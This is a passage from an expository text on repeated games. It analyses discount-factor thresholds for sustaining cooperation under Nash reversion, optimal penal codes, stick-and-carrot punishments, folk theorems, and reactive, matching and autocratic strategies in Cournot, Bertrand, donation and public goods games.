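| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.116 |
| 0.25 | 0.295 | 0.410 | 0.121 |
| 0.4 | 0.271 | 0.457 | 0.124 |
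| 9/17 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.125 |

At δ = 0.25, less than half the value needed for full cooperation, the firms get about 70% of the possible gain over the Nash equilibrium. Their customers pay for this gain through higher prices.

The firms can improve on the Nash outcome at any positive δ. If each produces slightly less than the Nash quantity, at 1/3 − x, the best deviation gains 9x²/4 and loses x/3 − 2x² in each later round. As x shrinks, the gain falls in proportion to x², but the loss falls only roughly in proportion to x. For a small enough x, the loss therefore outweighs the gain, however little the firms care about the future. With x = 0.01, the gain is about 0.0002 and the loss about 0.003 a round, so a δ of 0.067 is enough to deter deviation.

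A general result from Osaka City University covers two players who each choose a number. Some improvement on the Nash equilibrium is always sustainable if the payoffs are differentiable there and each player's payoff changes with the other's action. The argument also requires the Nash action to lie strictly inside the range of possible actions, so that a small change to a player's own action barely affects that player's payoff. It therefore doesn't apply to the public goods game, where the Nash contribution is zero, at the edge of the range, and even the first unit contributed lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.5.

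The result can also fail if payoffs jump. In an exercise on Bertrand competition from MIT OpenCourseWare, two firms with no costs each earn 1/8 if both charge the monopoly price of 1/2. A firm that undercuts slightly earns almost 1/4 in that period, but both firms then charge 0 forever, so the threshold discount factor is 1/2. Agreeing on a lower price wouldn't reduce the threshold, because undercutting nearly doubles a firm's profit at any price up to 1/2.

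### Public goods games with a known last round

These thresholds assume the players never know which round is the last. If they do know, backward induction rules out contributions to the public good in every round. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, gets a different answer by restricting the strategies players can choose.

In Seven's model, a player picks one probability of following a trigger rule and has to use it at every decision. The rule is to contribute fully until somebody fails to, and to contribute nothing after that. Whenever players don't follow the rule, they do the opposite of what it prescribes. A "simple Nash equilibrium" is a set of such probabilities from which no player gains by changing their own. In a game of H rounds without discounting, always following the rule is a simple Nash equilibrium exactly when

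(H − 1)(Nα − 1) ≥ 2(1 − α).

A player gains 1 − α for each unit kept and loses Nα − 1 per unit in each round of punishment. The factor of 2 comes from the timing of the first departure. A player who follows the rule almost every time is about equally likely to first depart from it in any of the H rounds, so on average about (H − 1)/2 rounds of punishment follow. In the four-player example, α is 0.5 and two rounds are enough. If α were 0.3, the group would need eight rounds.

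The restriction excludes the deviation that starts the unravelling. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, a player can contribute in every round but the last and then keep everything. In Seven's model, a player who wants to contribute less often in the last round must also contribute less often in the earlier rounds. The result is therefore relevant to people who settle on one rule for every round, but it does not make the trigger strategy credible for players who adjust their behaviour to the number of rounds left.

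### Is the punishment out of proportion?

The most obvious objection to Nash reversion is that it punishes a trivial deviation as severely as a large one. Suppose a Cournot firm produces 0.251 instead of the agreed 0.25. It gains about 0.00025 and its rival loses about the same. Both firms, including the one that kept to the agreement, then lose 1/72 in every later round. At δ = 0.9, each firm's future losses are worth 0.125 today, about 500 times the gain from deviating.

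If the strategy works, players who understand the rule and choose their actions precisely will not deviate, so the severity of the punishment does not reduce their payoffs. But responding more mildly to small deviations, as proportionate punishments do, would not make full cooperation any harder to sustain, as long as the punishment still outweighed the gain from deviating.

Ignoring small deviations altogether would be riskier. Suppose the public goods players overlook any shortfall of up to 1 unit. Each of them then gains 0.5 by contributing 9, so they all do. The tolerance just lowers the target to 9, and everyone gets 19 instead of 20. Comparing each contribution with the same player's previous one would be worse, because a player could then contribute 9, then 8, then 7 without setting off the punishment. If everyone did this, contributions would reach zero after ten rounds.

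A small change in an action can also do a lot of harm. In the price competition example, the smallest possible price cut takes the rival's whole profit. If the firms overlooked even penny cuts, each would have a reason to make one, and the agreement could collapse. A designer who wants some tolerance should therefore measure a deviation by how much it benefits the deviator and harms the others, not by its distance from the agreed action.

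The strict rule also requires all players to know exactly what they have agreed and what everyone has done. If one farmer thinks they agreed on 10 units before expenses and another thinks it was after expenses, an honest disagreement ends their cooperation for good. Patient players accept this risk for more deterrence than they need. In the public goods game at δ = 0.9, each player loses the equivalent of 90 units today under permanent reversion, while a deviation gains at most 5.

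## Choosing the length and severity of the punishment

For patient players, permanent reversion lasts longer than necessary. In the public goods game at δ = 0.9, a single round of full defection reduces each player's payoff by the equivalent of 9 units today, which is enough to deter any deviation. But even permanent full defection may not deter less patient players. A designer can adjust how many rounds the punishment lasts and what the players do during it.

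### A fixed number of rounds

Suppose that after any deviation, all players defect fully for k rounds, whatever happens during them, and then return to full cooperation. A player who deviates gains d − e immediately and loses e − n in each of the next k rounds. After that, payoffs are the same as if nobody had deviated. The players can therefore sustain full cooperation if

d − e ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ)(e − n).

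In the donation game, a player gains 1 by deviating and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so one round is enough if δ ≥ 0.5. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² ≥ 0.5, which holds when δ is at least about 0.37. The thresholds are the same in the public goods game, where the gain is also half of one round's loss.

| Rounds of full defection | Donation and public goods games | Cournot duopoly |
|---|---|---|
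| 1 | 0.500 | never enough |
| 2 | 0.366 | 0.673 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.584 |
| Permanent | 0.333 | 0.529 |

A Cournot firm gains 1/64 by deviating and loses only 1/72 in a round of Nash competition, so one round of punishment can't deter the firm, however patient it is. In general, the number of punishment rounds, k, must be greater than the gain from deviating divided by the loss per round, (d − e)/(e − n), because discounting makes the total loss over k rounds less than k times the loss in one.

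The threat is credible for the same reason as permanent reversion, since nothing a player does during the punishment changes its length.

Most of the deterrence comes from the first few rounds. In the donation game, replacing a two-round punishment with permanent defection lowers the minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation only from 0.37 to 0.33. Players who might start a punishment by mistake therefore have good reason to keep it short.

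### Simple penal codes

If permanent full defection is not enough to sustain cooperation, the players need a punishment worse than the Nash equilibrium. But outside a Nash equilibrium, at least one player can gain by doing something else, so the strategy also needs a threat against players who don't carry out the punishment, another against players who don't carry out that threat, and so on.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give an example in which the threatened punishments would have to keep getting longer. Two players get 1 each if both play C and −1 each if both play D. If only one plays D, that player gets −2 and the other gets 0. Suppose they agree to alternate between joint C and joint D so that each averages 0.1 a round. To punish a deviator, the other player has to play D, which lowers the deviator's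 average payoff by 0.1 and the punisher's by 2.1. The punisher will do this only if refusing would lead to a much longer punishment, and whoever has to carry out that punishment must face an even longer one for refusing. With discounting, even an endless punishment reduces a player's total payoff by a limited amount, so eventually no threat is large enough.

*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) avoids this escalation by repeating the same punishment. Abreu's "simple strategy profile" consists of the agreed path of play and one punishment path for each player. If a player deviates from any of these paths, including their own punishment, everybody starts that player's punishment from the beginning. A game with four players therefore needs only five paths, however many actions each player has.

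Abreu proves that players who discount the future can sustain any subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome with punishments that depend only on who deviated, at least if they don't randomise. Replacing each punishment in an equilibrium with the worst equilibrium for the player who deviated makes no deviation more attractive, and the new threats are credible because they are equilibria themselves. Players therefore don't need to "make the punishment fit the crime". For deterrence alone, a designer can treat small and large deviations alike, even when the punishment is harsher than full defection.

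The result depends on players choosing their actions simultaneously. *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2004) shows that its logic fails if players move in sequence within each round.

### The stick and the carrot

Abreu's theorem does not identify the worst equilibrium, but *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (Abreu, 1986) derives it for identical firms that all take the same action during a punishment. In this equilibrium, the firms produce a large quantity for one round (the stick) and then return to cooperation (the carrot). If any firm deviates during the punishment round, all the firms repeat that round.

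Suppose the two Cournot firms agree to produce 1/4 each and to punish any deviation by producing x each for one round. In the punishment round each earns x(1 − 2x), and a firm that switches to its best reply gains (1 − 3x)²/4. The strategy has to satisfy two conditions:

- Keeping to the agreement: 1/64 ≤ δ[1/8 − x(1 − 2x)]
- Keeping to the punishment: (1 − 3x)²/4 ≤ δ[1/8 − x(1 − 2x)]

The right-hand sides are the same because, after either kind of deviation, the firm earns the punishment profit instead of 1/8 in the next round.

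| Output per firm in the punishment round | Profit per firm | Lowest δ to keep to the agreement | Lowest δ to keep to the punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.111 | never enough | 0 |
| 3/8 | 0.094 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 5/12 | 0.069 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.500 |

A harsher stick deters deviations from the agreement better, but it also makes firms more tempted not to use it. The strategy works only if δ is high enough to deter both kinds of deviation, so the threshold for δ is lowest when the two temptations are equal. *Optimal Collusion with Limited Liability* (Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel, 2012) proves this for a large class of oligopoly games. In this example, the temptations are equal when 3x − 1 = 1/4, so x = 5/12. The threshold falls from 9/17 under permanent Nash reversion to 9/32, or about 0.28.

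Both firms carry out this punishment even though it lowers their own profits. If one produces 5/12, the other earns 5/72 by doing the same and could earn 1/64 more by producing only 7/24. But that would lead to another punishment round, which would cost it 1/18 in the next round. At δ = 9/32, that loss is worth 1/64 today, which exactly offsets the gain. The firm that kept to the agreement faces the same choice as the one that broke it, and it punishes because that is the quickest way back to cooperation, not out of anger or duty.

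More patient firms can choose from a range of sticks. At δ = 0.5, for example, any quantity from 3/8 to 1/2 works. Firms with a δ below 9/32 have to settle for less than full cooperation. Making the two temptations equal again, the lowest quantity they can sustain is

q = 1/3 − 8δ/27,

with a stick of 2/3 − q. At δ = 0.25 they can produce 0.259 each, and they get about 99% of the possible gain over the Nash equilibrium, compared with 70% under permanent Nash reversion.

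### When a longer punishment helps

Adding rounds to the stick does not lower the minimum discount factor δ needed for cooperation if the firms can make a single round as harsh as they like. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues show that reaching the lowest δ then requires putting all the severity into the first round, because discounting makes later losses count for less.

The result changes if something limits how harsh a round can be. Suppose neither firm can produce more than 3/8. One round at 3/8 works only if δ is at least 0.5, but two rounds lower the threshold to 0.366. A third full round would raise it back to 0.5, because a firm that cheated in the first round would only delay its return to cooperation from the fourth round to the fifth, which is too far off to matter much to an impatient firm. The best the firms can do is add a very mild third round, which lowers the threshold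 to 4/11, or about 0.364. This is still well above the 0.281 they could reach without the limit. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues therefore describe extra length as only an imperfect substitute for severity.

*Non‐Negative Quantity Constraints and the Duration of Punishment* (Lambertini and Sasaki, 2002) also finds that whether one round of punishment is enough depends on limits such as a ban on negative prices or quantities. Evidence from real markets is scarcer, but Billette de Villemeur and colleagues cite a 2006 study of petrol stations in Quebec. It found that after the provincial government set a minimum price, price wars became less severe but lasted longer, and average margins hardly changed. This fits the theory, although firms can also fight price wars for reasons other than punishment.

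The length of the punishment can also matter to patient firms if they want the harshest possible punishment rather than one that is just harsh enough. Theorists call a punishment globally optimal if no other equilibrium would leave the deviator worse off. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) points out that a punishment in which all firms act alike is not globally optimal if it leaves them more than their minmax payoff. The stick of 5/12 is not globally optimal because at δ = 9/32 the punishment and the cooperation that follows are worth 0.085 a round, more than the minmax payoff of 0.

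*On Globally Optimal Punishments in the Repeated Cournot Game* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2016) finds that a one-round punishment can be globally optimal for large cartels, but that small cartels may need two rounds. The duopoly illustrates how a second round can help. The harshest punishment is for each firm to produce 1, which drives the price to −1 and costs each firm 1. At δ = 8/9, one round of this exactly cancels the value of all later cooperation. At δ = 0.95, one round leaves each firm with the equivalent of 0.069 a round, and a second cuts this to 0.015.

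### Punishing only the offender

A punishment in which both firms act alike hurts the firm that kept the agreement as much as the one that broke it. Suppose instead that after a deviation, the offender produces 1/4 forever while the other firm produces 1/2. The price is then 1/4, so the offender earns 1/16 and the other firm earns 1/8, which is what it earned under the agreement.

The offender has no reason to resist, because 1/4 is its best reply to 1/2. The other firm could gain 1/64 by cutting its output to 3/8. But it would then become the offender and lose 1/16 in every later round. A firm that is thinking of breaking the original agreement faces exactly the same gain and loss. One condition therefore covers everything:

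1/64 ≤ (δ/(1 − δ)) × 1/16,

which holds if δ ≥ 1/5. This is lower than the 9/32 that the best symmetric stick requires, and the innocent firm pays nothing for it.

Ray goes through a similar series of improvements for the game with low, medium and high output from Abreu's 1988 paper. Each firm earns 10 if both keep output low, and 7 in the Nash equilibrium. A firm that deviates from low to medium output earns 15.

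| Punishment | Lowest δ |
|---|---|
| Both firms choose medium for ever | 5/8 (0.625) |
| Both choose high once, then return to low | 3/5 (0.600) |
| The offender chooses medium against high once, then low against medium for ever | 4/7 (0.571) |
| The offender chooses low against high for ever | 8/15 (0.533) |

In the last three rows, the players' willingness to carry out the punishment sets the threshold. In the last row, for instance, the punisher earns 7 a round and could earn 15 by switching to medium. Deterring a deviation from the agreement itself would require a δ of only 1/3.

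Asymmetric punishments are harder to design in richer games. In the 1986 paper, Abreu found that optimal asymmetric punishments had a complicated structure, and he could not describe them as fully as the symmetric ones. Asymmetric punishments also require the players to agree on who deviated, whereas a symmetric punishment only requires them to notice that somebody did.

### How harsh a punishment can be

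Since no punishment can hold a player below the minmax payoff m, a player who breaks an agreement worth e a round gets at least d once and m in every later round. No strategy can sustain full cooperation unless

δ ≥ (d − e)/(d − m).

If n = m, this limit is the same as the threshold for permanent Nash reversion, so no harsher punishment can make cooperation possible for less patient players. This is the case in the donation and public goods games, where the limit is 1/3, and, as Ray notes, in the Bertrand model of price competition. A designer can still shorten the punishment in these games.

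For the Cournot duopoly, the lower limit on δ is 1/9. Firms can reach it with a one-round punishment in the version from MIT OpenCourseWare, where prices can't fall below zero and production has a small cost. If each unit costs 0.01 and the firms have the capacity, they can punish a deviation by each producing about 1.53 units and selling them at a price of zero. Each firm then loses about 0.015, which at δ = 1/9 cancels the value of all later cooperation. Without the production cost, overproducing could reduce a firm's profit to zero but no lower, so the cost makes the cartel easier to sustain.

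### Adding a harmful action

Punishments in the donation game can be harsher if the players can harm each other, for example with the action that lowers its user's payoff by 0.5 and the other player's by 2. Adding that action lowers the minmax payoff from 0 to −2 without changing the Nash equilibrium.

If both players use the harmful action for one round after a deviation and then return to cooperation, each gets −2.5 in that round instead of 2. A deviation from cooperation gains 1, so the punishment deters it if 4.5δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 2/9. A player who defects during the punishment round gains 0.5 but must then repeat the punishment, which is not worthwhile if δ ≥ 1/9. The harmful action therefore lowers the threshold for sustaining cooperation from 1/3 to 2/9.

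With m = −2, the limit for any strategy is 1/5. The players can reach it by following the harmful round with permanent defection instead of a return to cooperation. This requires slightly less patience, but a single deviation ends their cooperation for good. The reward for carrying out the punishment is also smaller, because a player who goes through with the harmful round avoids another one but does not get cooperation back.

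The lecture handout *notes for repeated games* adds a similar action to a prisoner's dilemma in which joint cooperation pays each player 3, joint defection pays each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. A player facing the new action gets at most −1, and if both use it, each gets −2. In an infinitely repeated version, having both players use the new action for one round and then return to cooperation would lower the minimum discount factor that sustains cooperation from 1/3 to 1/5. No punishment could lower it further in that game.

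How much players gain from a harsher punishment depends on how far it takes them below the Nash payoff. Furusawa (1999), in *The Optimal Penal Code vs. Infinite Nash Reversion in Trade Liberalization*, finds this in a model of two countries that agree to keep tariffs low. In the usual punishment, each country returns to the tariff that suits it best. The harsher one is an embargo. How much lower the countries can keep their tariffs by threatening an embargo depends crucially on what a country still earns from exporting under the punitive tariff and would lose under an embargo.

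### Holding a player to the minmax payoff

Friedman's theorem on Nash reversion covers only agreements that give every player more than the Nash payoff, n. For example, Nash reversion can't sustain an agreement in which one Cournot firm always produces 1/2 and the other 1/4, because the second firm earns 1/16 and would prefer the Nash profit of 1/9. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the minmax payoff, m.

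Their strategy for two players works as follows:

1. The players keep to the agreement as long as nobody deviates.
2. After a deviation by either player, both play the action that holds the other to the minmax payoff, for a fixed number of rounds. They then return to the agreement.
3. If anyone deviates during the punishment, they start it again.

The punishment has to last long enough to cancel the gain from deviating. But it can't be so long that a player would rather have the minmax payoff forever than go through the punishment and return to the agreement. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a suitable length always exists if δ is close enough to 1.

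The strategy is designed to work for every possible agreement, not to minimize the patience players need. In the Cournot duopoly, it punishes by having each firm produce 1, which the firms would accept for even one round only if δ ≥ 8/9. The stick of 5/12 is a far better choice for firms that just want to share the market equally.

With three or more players, there may be no combination of actions that minmaxes everybody at once. The others then have to target the offender, which may lower their own payoffs more than the offender's. Threatening to punish them if they don't is not always enough to make them do it.

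Fudenberg and Maskin show this with a game in which three players each choose between two actions. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1, and otherwise each gets 0. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, so the minmax payoff is 0. But all three players always get the same payoff, so they can't punish one without punishing all, or reward a punisher without rewarding the offender.

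No subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff of less than 1/4. In any round, even if the players randomise, at least two of them choose the same action with probability 1/2 or more. The third player can choose that action too and get at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If α is the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium, a player who deviates in this way gets at least 1/4 now and an average of at least α in later rounds. The deviation is therefore unprofitable only if α ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δα, which means that α ≥ 1/4.

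To rule out such games, Fudenberg and Maskin assume full dimension, meaning that the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax level has as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, this set has to be a solid, not a surface or a line. The players can then raise one person's payoff slightly without changing anyone else's, so they can reward the punishers separately.

The strategy for three or more players adds a final phase. When player j deviates, the others hold j to the minmax payoff for a number of rounds, after which everyone except j gets a small permanent bonus. If another player deviates at any point, including by refusing to punish j, the punishment starts again with that player as the target. A player who refuses to punish j therefore loses the bonus permanently. Punishing j lowers a player's payoff for only a limited number of rounds, so the bonus outweighs this loss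 if players are patient enough. Player j has no reason to resist either, because j can't get more than the minmax payoff while being punished, and resisting would only prolong the punishment.

The bonus can be small only if the players are very patient. Ray's proof gives a δ that is guaranteed to be high enough. For example, a δ of about 0.997 is sufficient if every payoff is between −3 and 3, the punishment lasts five rounds, and the bonus is 0.1 per round. The true threshold may be much lower, since the proof assumes the worst case for every payoff.

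The four-player public goods game has full dimension, because the players can change their contributions separately, but the construction doesn't help there because n = m. Even where a harsher punishment exists, full dimension isn't necessary. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) replaces it with the weaker condition that no two players rank all outcomes, including lotteries over them, in the same way. The three-player game above violates even this condition.

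## Answering partial defection in proportion

The punishments described so far treat small and large deviations alike. A proportionate strategy responds mildly to a small deviation and harshly to a large one. The simplest is the matching strategy, which extends tit-for-tat to any number of actions. A player who uses it cooperates fully in the first round and then copies the other player's level of cooperation from the previous round.

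Matching is hard to exploit. In the three-level donation game, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 more than the cooperator in that round. That is also the largest total lead an opponent can build against a matching player, however long they play, because whenever the opponent gives less than the full amount, the matching player gives the same reduced amount in the next round.

### The smallest deviation sets the threshold

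Against a matching player, a player bears the cost of an action now and receives its benefit in the next round, when the other player copies it. Moderating instead of cooperating saves 0.5 now but reduces the next round's benefit from 3 to 2. Defecting saves 1 but reduces that benefit to 0.

| Deviation from cooperating | Cost saved now | Benefit lost next round | Lowest δ that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
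| Moderate | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |

Matching therefore sustains full cooperation only if δ is at least 0.5, whereas punishing with permanent full defection requires a δ of only 1/3. At δ = 0.4, a player would not fully defect against a matching partner but would gain by moderating in every round, which a designer who checked only full defection would miss.

The threshold for each deviation is the cost it saves divided by the benefit it loses. Small deviations are the hardest to deter here because the last units of cost add the least benefit. Going from defection to moderation costs 0.5 and gives the other player 2, but going from moderation to cooperation costs another 0.5 and gives only 1 more. If benefits rose in proportion to costs, every deviation would have the same threshold.

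With a continuous range of levels, the problem can get worse. In McAvoy and Hauert's donation game, where a level s costs 2s, the best common level is about 0.8. At that level, one more unit of cost yields exactly one more unit of benefit, so a player who gives slightly less saves as much now as they lose a round later, and any discounting makes the saving worth more than the loss. Matching can sustain only the level at which an extra unit of cost yields 1/δ units of benefit. At δ = 0.9 this level is about 0.75, and the players lose less than 1% of their payoff. At δ = 0.5 it is about 0.46, and each player gets 2.08 instead of 2.39. Permanent reversion would sustain the best level at either value of δ.

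The Cournot duopoly works the same way. If each firm copies the other's last output, neither gains by deviating when both produce 1/(3 + δ). This quantity is always more than the efficient 1/4, but at δ = 0.9 it is only 0.256.

In a group, players also have to decide whose contribution to match. Suppose each player in the four-player public goods game contributes the average of what the other three contributed in the previous round. Withholding a unit then saves a player 0.5 and lowers the others' total contribution by 1 in the next round, by 2/3 in the round after, and so on. Full contribution is a best reply only if δ ≥ 0.6. If everyone matches the lowest contribution instead, δ ≥ 1/3 is enough, as under permanent reversion, but one player's slip then lowers contributions permanently.

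### Would a player carry out the matching punishment?

These thresholds show when two matching strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but not that a player would want to match a deviation after it has happened. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only at δ = 1/2. *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kalai, Samet and Stanford, 1988) shows that this fragility is general.

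Their argument rests on a principle they call subgame parity. If two histories leave Column with the same plan for the rest of the game, Row must get the same payoff after both in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because Row is choosing a best reply to the same plan. If Column plays tit-for-tat, Column's plan depends only on Row's last move, so Column's own last move doesn't affect what Row can earn from then on. But if Row also plays tit-for-tat, Row cooperates after Column cooperates and defects after Column defects. Both can be best replies only if cooperating and defecting are equally good for Row.

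Kalai and colleagues set the payoff from joint defection to 0 and from joint cooperation to 1. Tit-for-tat against itself is then subgame perfect only if the temptation payoff is exactly 1/(1 − δ) and the sucker's payoff is exactly −δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. These two payoffs add to 1, so the game must be additive. In a two-action donation game with cost c and benefit b, the condition is δ = c/b. When it holds, every sequence of moves is a best reply to tit-for-tat.

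With three levels, even this coincidence is impossible. Whatever happened in the last round, the value of each action against a matching player is its discounted benefit minus its cost:

- Cooperate: 3δ − 1
- Moderate: 2δ − 0.5
- Defect: 0

Matching requires each of these actions after some history, so it is subgame perfect only if all three have equal value. Cooperating and moderating have equal value only at δ = 0.5, and moderating and defecting only at δ = 0.25, so no δ makes three-level matching subgame perfect in this game.

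At δ = 0.5, for example, a player is willing to answer moderation with moderation, but would rather cooperate than answer defection with defection. At δ = 0.9, a player would rather cooperate in both cases, because cooperating now leads the opponent to cooperate in the next round. In these cases, the victim would prefer not to carry out the threat that deters the deviation.

### How far the result extends

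The main proposition of Kalai and colleagues applies to many strategies besides tit-for-tat. They call a strategy "reactive" if it ignores the player's own past moves, even if it uses the opponent's entire history. Suppose the first player uses a reactive strategy, the second uses any strategy, and neither randomises. If the pair is subgame perfect over even a tiny interval of the second player's discount factors, both players defect in every round.

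The proof compares two histories in which Row made the same moves but Column made different ones. Column's plan is the same after both, so Row must earn the same discounted total after both. This total is a power series in δ, and two power series that agree throughout an interval have the same coefficients, so Row's payoff in each round must be the same after either history. Since the four payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma all differ, the players' moves in each round must also be the same. Column's moves therefore don't affect future play, so Column has no reason to cooperate.

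In closing remarks, Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to two wider classes of game. In the first, each player's payoff reveals the other's. In the second, which includes the three-level donation game, a player who changes their action always changes their own payoff, whatever the opponent does. When full defection is not dominant, the argument holds only if both players use reactive strategies and the equilibrium survives small changes in both discount factors. Play in every round must then be a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, which again rules out cooperation in a dilemma.

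The Cournot duopoly belongs to neither class. A firm whose rival produces 1/4, for instance, earns 1/8 whether it produces 1/4 or 1/2. A separate result, discussed below, covers duopolies.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that reactive equilibria don't seem to be reasonable solutions to the discounted prisoner's dilemma. This conclusion depends on requiring subgame perfection. Between players who never deviate, matching works in the three-level game at every δ from 0.5 upwards.

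### How generous a response can be

Lesigang and colleagues ask only for a Nash equilibrium, and they assume that players care about their long-run average payoff, without discounting. They also let players randomise. Under these conditions they describe every reactive strategy that is a Nash equilibrium against itself, for any additive game with a finite number of actions. A strategy qualifies if and only if there is some set of actions for which all of the following hold:

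1. The strategy answers any action in the set with another action in the set, and its opening move leads to play within the set.
2. An opponent who repeats one action from the set for ever gets the same payoff whichever action it is.
3. An opponent who repeats an action from outside the set gets no more than that.

The smallest such set contains exactly the actions that the strategy uses against itself. With three actions there are seven possible sets, and so seven classes of equilibrium. One class contains the strategies that settle on full cooperation, and another contains those that settle on moderation.

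The hard part of proving this is working out what a strategy earns against itself. With three actions, two players can be in nine situations, and the usual method requires the long-run frequency of each. The theorem avoids this calculation. A reactive player's long-run behaviour depends only on how often the opponent plays each action, not on the order. Since payoffs in an additive game also depend only on these frequencies, we can replace any opponent with one who picks actions at random in the same proportions. This opponent's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from repeating each action for ever. For example, a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting against a matching player averages 1, halfway between the 2 from always cooperating and the 0 from always defecting.

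The same is true when the strategy plays against itself. Its payoff is a weighted average of what the constant actions would earn, so it can equal the highest of these payoffs only if every action with a positive weight earns that much. This gives the second and third conditions.

For a strategy that settles on full cooperation in the three-level game, the theorem reduces to two limits. An opponent who always cooperates gets 2 a round. One who always moderates pays 0.5 and receives whatever the strategy gives in response, so the response to moderation must satisfy

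3 × P(cooperate) + 2 × P(moderate) ≤ 2.5.

An opponent who always defects pays nothing, so after defection the same sum can be at most 2.

A player can therefore answer moderation by cooperating or moderating with equal probability. After a defection, a player can cooperate two times out of three and defect otherwise, or moderate every time. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* gives the same two-thirds limit for the two-action game, where a player can forgive a defection with probability at most 1 − c/b.

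Under both limits, the expected benefit that a player withholds must at least equal the cost that the other player saved. Moderation saves 0.5, so the benefit must fall by at least 0.5 from its usual 3. Defection saves 1, so the benefit must fall by at least 1. By this measure, matching is not really proportionate, because it withholds twice what a moderator saved and three times what a defector saved.

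Players with longer memories can spread the penalty over several rounds. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* considers strategies that count how often the other player defected in the last n rounds. For each defection, the chance of cooperating must fall by at least c/(nb). A defection stays in memory for n rounds, so at this minimum the defector's total expected loss is again c, the cost saved by defecting.

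The theorem also applies if the middle action is the harmful one, which reduces its user's payoff by 0.5 and the other player's by 2. A player who punishes defection with this action can cooperate after up to 80% of defections, compared with two thirds when punishing with defection. No reactive equilibrium settles on mutual harm, though, because a player could always do better by defecting.

### Why the two results do not conflict

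Matching easily meets both limits. It gives 2 after moderation and 0 after defection, so it is a Nash equilibrium without discounting. But it is not subgame perfect, because the victim of a defection would rather overlook it than punish it. The same is true of tit-for-tat between patient players.

Suppose instead that both players use a more generous strategy, tossing the coin after moderation and cooperating with probability two-thirds after defection. They soon return to cooperating after any history of play, and a few bad rounds don't affect a long-run average. Neither player can average more than 2, so the strategy is subgame perfect without discounting.

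But with any discounting, it is not even a Nash equilibrium. A player saves the cost now but loses the benefit a round later, so the penalty has to be larger by a factor of 1/δ. The limits become 3 − 0.5/δ after moderation and 3 − 1/δ after defection, or about 2.44 and 1.89 at δ = 0.9. A strategy that gives exactly these amounts makes all three actions equally good after every history, so it is subgame perfect at δ = 0.9. Slightly more patient players would rather cooperate than carry out the punishment, and slightly less patient players would rather defect from the start. If players can randomise, a subgame-perfect response therefore exists for any δ of at least 1/3, but each response works for only one δ.

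Equalizers are strategies that leave the opponent indifferent between all actions. *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* gives the conditions for them in two-action games with discounting, and each condition includes the discount factor δ. The paper also notes that two equalizers always form a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can change their own payoff by deviating.

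### A continuous range of actions

Players who can choose any level of cooperation can fine-tune a response without randomising. *Global Dynamics in Repeated Games with Additively Separable Payoffs* (Kamihigashi and Furusawa, 2010) studies subgame-perfect equilibria in which each player's action is a fixed function of the other's last action. In an additive game, a player's action affects that player's own payoff only directly today and through the other player's response tomorrow. Kamihigashi and Furusawa call the combined value of these two effects the effective payoff. If each player's response keeps the other's effective payoff constant, neither can gain by deviating after any history.

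Suppose the players in a donation game can choose any fraction s between 0 and 1, which costs s and gives the other player 3s. Below δ = 1/3, the only equilibrium of this kind is for both to give nothing. At exactly 1/3, the players can match each other one for one. More patient players can respond less strongly, by answering s with

1 − (1 − s)/(3δ).

At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a player who gives nothing receives 0.63 of a full donation in the next round. The shortfall shrinks from 1 to 0.37, then to 0.14 and 0.05, as the players respond to each other, so cooperation recovers gradually. Under one-for-one matching, the full shortfall would alternate between the players forever.

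In some such equilibria, cooperation does not recover after a defection. Kamihigashi and Furusawa also study two firms that set prices, and assume that the owners value the logarithm of profit, which makes the game additive. In the equilibria they construct, each firm follows its rival's price cuts but not its price rises. If the equilibrium is efficient, in the sense that no other equilibrium of this kind is better for both firms, a firm answers a cut with a smaller one and prices return to their old level. In some less efficient equilibria, a small cut sets off a price war that ends at the Nash price.

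An earlier version of the paper, *Immediately Reactive Equilibria in Infinitely Repeated Games with Additively Separable Continuous Payoffs* (2008), proves a kind of folk theorem for games in which a player's own payoff always rises or always falls with their own action. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any pair of actions that gives both more than their minmax payoffs. The response functions still have to fit the players' discount factors.

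### Autocratic strategies

McAvoy and Hauert call a strategy autocratic if it enforces a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered such strategies for the two-action prisoner's dilemma in 2012, and McAvoy and Hauert extend them to games with any set of actions, with or without discounting.

An autocratic player may need only two actions, even if the opponent has infinitely many. In the continuous donation game, the player can donate either nothing or the maximum, with probabilities determined by the opponent's last donation. To fix the opponent's payoff, the player raises the opponent's expected benefit in the next round by 1/δ for each unit of cost the opponent incurred. The discounted gain then exactly offsets the cost of every donation, as with the equalizers above. The player still needs a response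 to every possible donation.

This form of control requires δ to be at least the cost of the maximum donation divided by its benefit. In McAvoy and Hauert's example, the maximum donation level of 2 has a cost of 4 and a benefit of about 4.91, so δ must be at least 0.81. Other autocratic strategies are extortionate and hold the opponent's gain over mutual defection to a fixed fraction of the player's own. Generous ones ensure the player never earns more than the opponent.

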